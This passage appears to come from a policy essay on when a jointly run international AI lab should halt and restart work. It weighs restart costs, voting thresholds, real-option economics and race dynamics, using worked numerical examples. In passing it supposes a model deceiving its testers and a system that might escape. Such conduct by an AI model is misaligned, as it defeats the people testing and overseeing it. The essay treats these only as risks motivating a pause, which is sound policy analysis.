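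Fixing resumption criteria in advance would make it harder for members to add conditions later, as the European governments did with GM crops. If nobody writes the criteria, a halt can continue for years, as it did in Italy. A 2005 law there required anyone growing a GM plant to follow an official protocol for that species, but set no deadline for drafting the protocols. Nineteen years later, the agriculture ministry had not approved one. Italy had hosted about 300 field trials between 1992 and 2004 but approved no new ones in the following two decades, according to *The history of GM crops in Italy*.

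Criteria written before a halt may also fit the actual problem badly. A treaty might require better protection of the weights before work resumes, but the lab might then stop because a model had deceived its testers. To handle this, the founders could give members who vote for a halt 30 days to state what evidence would end it, and have the halt lapse if they did not. Those members could still ask for something impossible, so an independent panel would need the power to reject such demands.

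If the members still can't agree, the founders could let another body decide, as the Commission eventually did for Bt11. That body would need a binding deadline, since the Commission left the deadlock in place for years. It would also have great power over the lab. Governments that had joined to keep the United States from controlling AGI would be unlikely to want an American official to decide, and the United States might not accept anyone else.

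## Weighing restart costs against an irreversible release

The founders of a joint lab would have to choose its voting rules before they knew what a restart would cost. Three of nine votes might be enough to start a halt that members could undo at no cost, but the founders would want a higher threshold if a halt could destroy the program. Economists have studied similar choices since the 1970s, mostly about land, pollution and mines.

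### The value of waiting to learn

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop wild land when the development is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain. They showed that comparing average costs and benefits leaves out the value of waiting for better information, which they called quasi-option value. Claude Henry made the same point that year in *Investment Decisions under Uncertainty*.

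The two-period version in *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) also fits the decision to publish a model's weights. Suppose publishing them brings a benefit of 10 in the first year, and the model has an 80 percent chance of being safe. After the first year, publication brings another 100 if the model is safe and a loss of 200 if it is not. The lab will know whether the model is safe by the end of the first year.

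- **Publish now:** 10 + 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 50
- **Wait, then publish only if the model is safe:** 0.8 × 100 = 80

An analyst who ignored the new information would value waiting at 40, the average result of publishing a year later, and would publish now. This undervalues waiting by 40, which is the quasi-option value. Even though publishing is irreversible, the lab should not wait if the first-year benefit is large enough. If that benefit were 50 instead of 10, publishing now would be worth 90, more than waiting is worth.

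Now suppose the lab can learn whether the model is safe only by halting its work, and that a restart costs R. The lab restarts only if the model proves safe, so waiting is worth 0.8 × (100 − R). That is still better than publishing now if R is below 37.5.

The value of waiting also depends on two conditions. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, points out that postponing a decision gains nothing unless the decision maker learns something in the meantime. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on how companies adopt AI, notes that an option requires a credible right to act later. That right is weak for a lab whose members may never agree to restart.

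### When acting and waiting both do lasting damage

A government that delays cutting pollution may allow permanent harm, but if it acts at once, companies may have to spend money they can't recover on equipment that turns out to be unnecessary. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) analyzes the tension between these two risks. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) summarizes an earlier model of Kolstad's. In that model, if the policy has no sunk (unrecoverable) costs, the faster people learn about the damage, the less they should pollute now. If some of the cost is sunk, uncertainty can favor either acting now or waiting.

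In Pindyck's own basic model, a government can stop emissions for good at a cost that is entirely sunk, while the harm done by each unit of pollution changes unpredictably. The government should not act as soon as the expected benefits equal the costs. It should wait until the harm is larger than that by a factor of γ/(γ − 1), where

γ = ½ − α/σ² + √((α/σ² − ½)² + 2r/σ²)

Here α is the expected growth rate of the harm, σ measures how much it fluctuates from year to year, and r is the interest rate. With no expected growth, an interest rate of 4 percent and fluctuations of 20 percent, γ is 2, so the harm should be twice the ordinary break-even level. With fluctuations of 10 percent, it should be about 1.4 times that level.

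This is a serious argument against halting an AI program at the first sign of danger. But in the model, the policy is permanent and the harm builds up gradually. A lab can usually recover part of what it loses in a halt, and an AI catastrophe might happen before anyone has time to reconsider.

Climate economists have compared the irreversibility of sunk investment with that of greenhouse gas accumulation. In the numerical models of Fisher and Narain (2003), sunk investment has the larger effect on the best policy. Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, agrees that economic irreversibility is often larger and attributes it partly to political inflexibility. These findings concern power plants and greenhouse gases, so the sizes of the effects do not carry over to AI. But the findings do rule out the assumption that environmental or safety harm always outweighs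 the sunk costs of preventing it.

### Mothballed mines

Mine owners face restart costs regularly. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, describes a model by Brennan and Schwartz in which the owner of a closed mine has to spend money to prevent flooding and cave-ins, and more to reopen it. Owners therefore keep some unprofitable mines open in case the price recovers, and leave some shut that would be profitable in case it falls again. Many copper mines that opened in the 1970s were still running in the mid-1980s, when the real price of copper was at its lowest since the Great Depression.

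Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, finds the same hesitation among firms in general. In a simple version of the theory, opening costs k, closing costs l, production costs w per unit, and the interest rate is ρ. If the price P is not expected to change, the owner should

open if P > w + ρk, and close if P < w − ρl

Suppose a mine costs 100 a year to run, 200 to open and 100 to close, and the interest rate is 10 percent. The owner opens it when the price of a year's output rises above 120 and closes it when the price falls below 90. Between those prices, the owner leaves the mine as it is, whether open or closed. Uncertainty about the price widens the range. *Perishable Investment and Hysteresis in Capital Formation* describes the same behavior in firms with assets that quickly become worthless when unused, such as a network of dealers. A pretraining team may also lose its value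 quickly if it sits idle.

For an AI lab, the level of danger takes the place of the price. Members who expect a costly restart would wait for strong evidence of danger before halting. After halting, they would want the danger to fall well below the level that led them to halt before they restarted, since they might otherwise soon have to stop again. Restart costs can therefore prolong a halt even under a voting rule that makes it easy to resume.

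### A rule for when to pause

A simple rule brings the two sides together. A lab should pause if

p × q × D > C + R

The terms are:

- **p** is the probability of a disaster if the lab does not pause.
- **q** is the share of that risk the pause removes. If p is 10 percent and q is 0.3, pausing lowers the risk to 7 percent.
- **D** is the damage the disaster would do.
- **C** is the cost of the delay itself, including idle staff and machines and benefits that arrive late.
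- **R** is the expected restart cost, including any lasting loss.

D, C and R have to be in the same unit, such as billions of dollars. If D is 1,000, q is 0.3 and C is 3, the lab should pause when p is higher than (3 + R)/300.

| Restart cost R | Pause if the probability of disaster is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 12 | 5% |
| 57 | 20% |
| 147 | 50% |
| 297 | 100% (never pause) |

A small chance of never restarting can account for most of R. If there is a 90 percent chance of a restart that costs 5 and a 10 percent chance of losing a program worth 75, R is 4.5 + 7.5 = 12.

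An R of 12 makes the threshold five times as high, so founders who ignore restart costs can make a large mistake. But there is still a case for leaning toward a halt. Failing to pause loses 300 − 15 = 285 on average if a disaster is coming, while pausing loses 15 if none is. The first mistake is therefore 19 times as bad as the second, compared with 99 times if restarting is free. The two become equally bad only when R reaches 147, about half the harm that the pause would prevent.

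The size of the disaster matters even more. A D of 1,000 billion dollars is low for the catastrophes that worry supporters of a pause. If D were 100 times as large, the threshold for an R of 12 would be only 0.05 percent. Restart costs would then hardly affect the decision, unless the halt could itself cause harm on a similar scale.

### False alarms and the number of votes

People who vote on a halt sometimes see danger where there is none. Suppose nine members review the program, and one review in 100 concerns a real danger that will end in disaster. Each member votes to halt 60 percent of the time if the danger is real and 10 percent of the time if it is not, independently of the others. The table shows the average loss per review from needless halts and from missed dangers, using the earlier values of D, q and C.

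| Votes needed to halt | False alarms that cause a halt | Real dangers missed | Loss if R = 0 | Loss if R = 12 | Loss if R = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.3% | 2.5% | **0.23** | 0.86 | 3.36 |
| 4 | 0.8% | 9.9% | 0.32 | **0.41** | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 26.7% | 0.79 | 0.77 | **0.69** |

If restart costs are zero, the best threshold for a halt is three votes. Four is better once R is above about 2, and five once R is above about 52. A threshold of six, a two-thirds supermajority, makes sense only if R is above about 220. In this example, moderate restart costs justify requiring one more vote, and only very large ones justify making a halt as hard to approve as a release.

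The result depends on how often real dangers occur. If only one review in 1,000 concerned a real danger, the best threshold would be four votes with free restarts and five with an R of 12. Real governments also influence each other, so several may make the same mistake at once.

Some false alarms may be deliberate. Alaga and Schuett warn that developers who have fallen behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up. A member with its own national AI program could have the same motive. A higher threshold helps against one such member, but it also makes real dangers easier to miss. Evidence that an independent panel can check would help more because it doesn't have that drawback.

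### Members who pull the brake too late

A high R delays a halt if the danger grows over time. Suppose p starts at 1 percent and doubles every two months. If restarting had no downside, members would halt immediately. With an R of 12, they would wait for p to reach 5 percent, which takes more than four and a half months. Waiting that long makes sense if R really is 12, because it avoids unnecessary halts, but if members overestimate R, they run a risk for no reason.

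Members may also count only their own share of the costs. Suppose one government would pay half of C and R but suffer only 5 percent of the worldwide damage. Its costs would be 7.5 and its share of the harm avoided would be 15 × p, so it would vote to halt only if p were above 50 percent, while the threshold for the whole world is 5 percent. Charging every member for a restart in advance would reduce this gap, because no government would face a large bill as a result of its vote.

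### One long pause or several short ones

Suppose researchers need 12 months of paused time to make the next model safer. The lab could halt once for a year, or halt four times for three months each and work normally in between. The delay costs 3 in total either way. The table compares three possible patterns of restart cost, chosen so that a one-year halt always has an R of 12.

| How R depends on the length of a halt | One halt of 12 months | Four halts of 3 months |
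|---|---|---|
| R is always 12 | 15 | 51 |
| R is 1 for each month | 15 | 15 |
| R is the number of months squared, divided by 12 | 15 | 6 |

A fixed restart cost favors one long halt, because the lab incurs it every time it stops. A cost that rises more than proportionally with the length of a halt favors several short halts. If the cost is proportional to length, dividing the halt doesn't change the total, although each extra month still costs more than it would if restarting were free.

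An AI lab that pauses probably faces several kinds of setback. Safety reviews and reassembling a cluster take roughly the same effort however long the pause lasts. Departures build up month by month, and may speed up as colleagues follow each other. Losing ground to a rival can suddenly become much more serious when that rival moves into first place. The pauses of 2026 suggest that the first few weeks do little damage, so a lab should not be too afraid of a short stop to investigate an alarm.

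If the investigation shows that the problem will take a year to solve, the members should plan for a year-long halt. A lab that extends a three-month halt three times may suffer all the damage of a long one without having made long-term plans for its staff or chips.

In Gan's main scenario, a month-long pause reduces risk more if it comes earlier. Total risk is measured as cumulative hazard, H, where the chance of avoiding disaster is e^(−H). A one-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, when AI progress accelerates, lowers H by 0.117 if the lab divides its computing power as usual, and by 0.255 if it moves its research computing to safety work. If H starts at 1, the chance of avoiding disaster rises from 37 percent to 41 percent in the first case and 47 percent in the second.

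The benefit of pausing shrinks as takeoff continues, and a pause that begins after about month 16 does more harm than good. By then the existing AI model is dangerous to keep running, and new safety knowledge can prevent little of the remaining risk. Including restart costs in the analysis would make that cutoff earlier, so a lab with a high R has a stronger reason to pause early if it pauses at all.

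### Probabilities that nobody knows

Nobody can measure p or q for an event that has never happened, but members can still use the rule in reverse. They can calculate how likely a disaster would have to be to change the decision, then argue about whether it is that likely. They do not need to agree on an exact probability if all their estimates fall on the same side of 5 percent.

If the estimates are far apart, their average is a reasonable guide. Suppose half the experts put p at 0.1 percent, half put it at 20 percent, and the members trust both groups equally. The average is about 10 percent, so a pause is worthwhile even though half the experts think it is a mistake.

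Under this reasoning, if D is large enough, even a tiny p justifies a pause, and the members would never be able to restart. They should therefore apply the same reasoning to rare disasters that a pause could cause, such as a hostile government gaining control of the technology. This makes the calculation fairer, but the answer then depends on several guesses instead of one.

### A pause that teaches nothing

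If a pause only postpones the danger, q is close to zero. With R at 12, lowering q from 0.3 to 0.03 raises the threshold from 5 percent to 50 percent. Much of the disagreement about pausing is therefore about how people learn.

Fisher and Hanemann distinguish between information that people can get without development and information they can get only through development. An oil company has to drill to learn how much oil lies under the seabed, but biologists can study the medicinal value of wild plants without clearing the land. Arrow and Fisher's argument for waiting applies to cases like the plants. The need to drill strengthens the case for some development, although a few exploratory wells may be enough.

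Researchers can study an existing model's inner workings during a halt, but they may discover some dangers only in more capable models or after wide use. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, argues that if regulators learn about harms mainly from real use, society should generally adopt AI faster so that problems come to light sooner. The argument is stronger if society can reverse the adoption, so it is most convincing for products a company can withdraw and least convincing for published weights or a system that might escape.

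In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) find that gradual adoption is best when society can learn about the risks over time. A halted lab could apply the same idea by continuing small, isolated experiments, which would raise q by helping researchers learn and lower R by keeping the team in practice.

### A rival that keeps going

A pause can also increase the danger if a less careful developer takes the lead. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives an illustrative example with two countries. The chance of human extinction is 50 percent if one country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes.

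If the first country pauses and the rival continues, the risk rises from 50 to 60 percent, so q is negative and the pause is not justified at any restart cost. If both pause, q is 0.8. If the rival pauses with probability x, the risk is 10x + 60(1 − x) percent, which is below 50 percent when x is above 20 percent. On these numbers, a country should pause even if it thinks the rival will probably keep going.

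The calculation includes only extinction. A country that feared living under its rival's control would want to be more confident. Carlsmith mainly argues that each country may prefer to go slowly if the other does, because rushing would add 40 percentage points of extinction risk. In a classic arms race, by contrast, each side does better by building more weapons whatever the other does.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) examines when such a mutual pause would last. The pause is more stable when the winner of the race gains less. Moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence also helps, because neither side can be sure that a final sprint would succeed. Evidence that superintelligence is close could therefore make a pause harder to keep just as it became more urgent.

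### Whether an early pause makes later ones easier

Some supporters of an immediate pause argue that it would be worthwhile even if current models were not very dangerous. Governments and labs would build the systems and procedures needed to stop development, find out what goes wrong, and show the public that they can control the technology. If an emergency later required a pause, they would already have tried one.

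The rule can include this benefit. Suppose an early pause does 1 unit more harm than it prevents, but lowers R for a later pause from 12 to 8. If there is a 50 percent chance that the lab will need the later pause, the early one avoids 2 units of harm on average, which outweighs the 1 unit it adds.

An early pause could also make later ones harder. Governments learned a lot about stopping a disease from the Covid-19 lockdowns, but the lockdowns also produced opposition that could make the next one harder. If an early AI pause achieved nothing visible and let a rival catch up, members might resist another. Carlsmith also worries that a badly designed pause could cause a backlash without making anyone safer.

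OpenAI's second pause of 2026 came only about a month after its first and stopped more of its work. This fits the idea that practice helps, although the company also had a new security failure to deal with. A short pause with a clear task and a public account of the results seems more likely to build support than an open-ended one. It would also let the members measure the restart cost instead of guessing it.

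### A readiness plan for a joint lab

The founders can lower R before the lab opens, when they do not yet know who will want a halt. Alaga and Schuett relay advice that companies should plan how to use the computing power a pause would free and avoid promising release dates, but a joint lab would need a broader plan.

| Arrangement | What the founders settle in advance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
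| Guaranteed pay | A year's salary for staff during a halt, and a bonus for key people on restart | People may stay but lose interest or practice |
| Reserve fund | Money that members have already paid in and the lab can use without a new vote | A large fund can make it easy to put off a decision |
| Small-scale work | A size limit below which training continues during a halt | A halt over a dangerous method may have to cover small runs too |
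| Other uses for chips | A list of approved tasks, and leases the lab can end within 90 days | Tenants may be hard to find if many labs halt together |
| Rehearsed restarts | A yearly exercise in which staff stop a run and rebuild it from records | It will not reveal every problem of a full-size run |

Staff pay and the reserve fund should probably come first, because a team is harder to replace than chips. The reserve would also divide the cost of a halt among members before they vote, so that none opposes a halt just to avoid paying for it.

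The founders could divide the plan into two stages. For the first six weeks of any halt, the lab would keep its staff and chips in place while investigators looked for the cause. The members would then decide whether to restart or extend the halt. If they extended it, staff would move to their planned safety roles and the lab would lease out its spare chips.

Suppose the plan costs 1 a year and lowers the restart cost, R, from 12 to 4. It pays for itself if the chance of a halt is above 12.5 percent a year. It would also lower the threshold for pausing from 5 percent to about 2.3 percent, so the members could respond to weaker warnings.

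### Readiness and trust

A lab that can restart quickly may find it harder to convince others that it has really stopped. A rival that sees a paid team, a full reserve and regular drills may conclude that the halt is a short break and prepare to resume as well. The American government kept its ability to test nuclear weapons after signing the 1963 treaty, but it could watch from a distance for Soviet atmospheric tests, which are much harder to hide than software experiments.

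Carlsmith's example can show both effects. Suppose the rival has a 60 percent chance of joining a pause, so the risk of extinction is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 60 = 30 percent. Suppose also that being ready to restart quickly would lower the risk from 60 to 52 percent if the rival kept going. This readiness would help if it did not affect the rival's choice. But if it lowered the rival's chance of joining to 40 percent, the total risk would rise to about 35 percent. Readiness makes the world safer only if the rival's chance of joining stays above about 52 percent.

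The founders could reduce the suspicion by keeping staff ready while making the machines slower to restart. Inspectors could seal the largest clusters, and the treaty could require 30 days' public notice before anyone removed the seals. The lab would keep its staff and know-how, but it could not resume in secret. Other developers would have to accept similar inspections. Otherwise, the lab would give them a 30-day head start.

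Some members may want the halt to be permanent. For them a high restart cost is an advantage, so they would have good reason to vote against a reserve fund or practice runs. Measures that protect a temporary halt by making a restart easier would undermine a permanent one, so the founders should settle which kind of halt they want before they design the plan.
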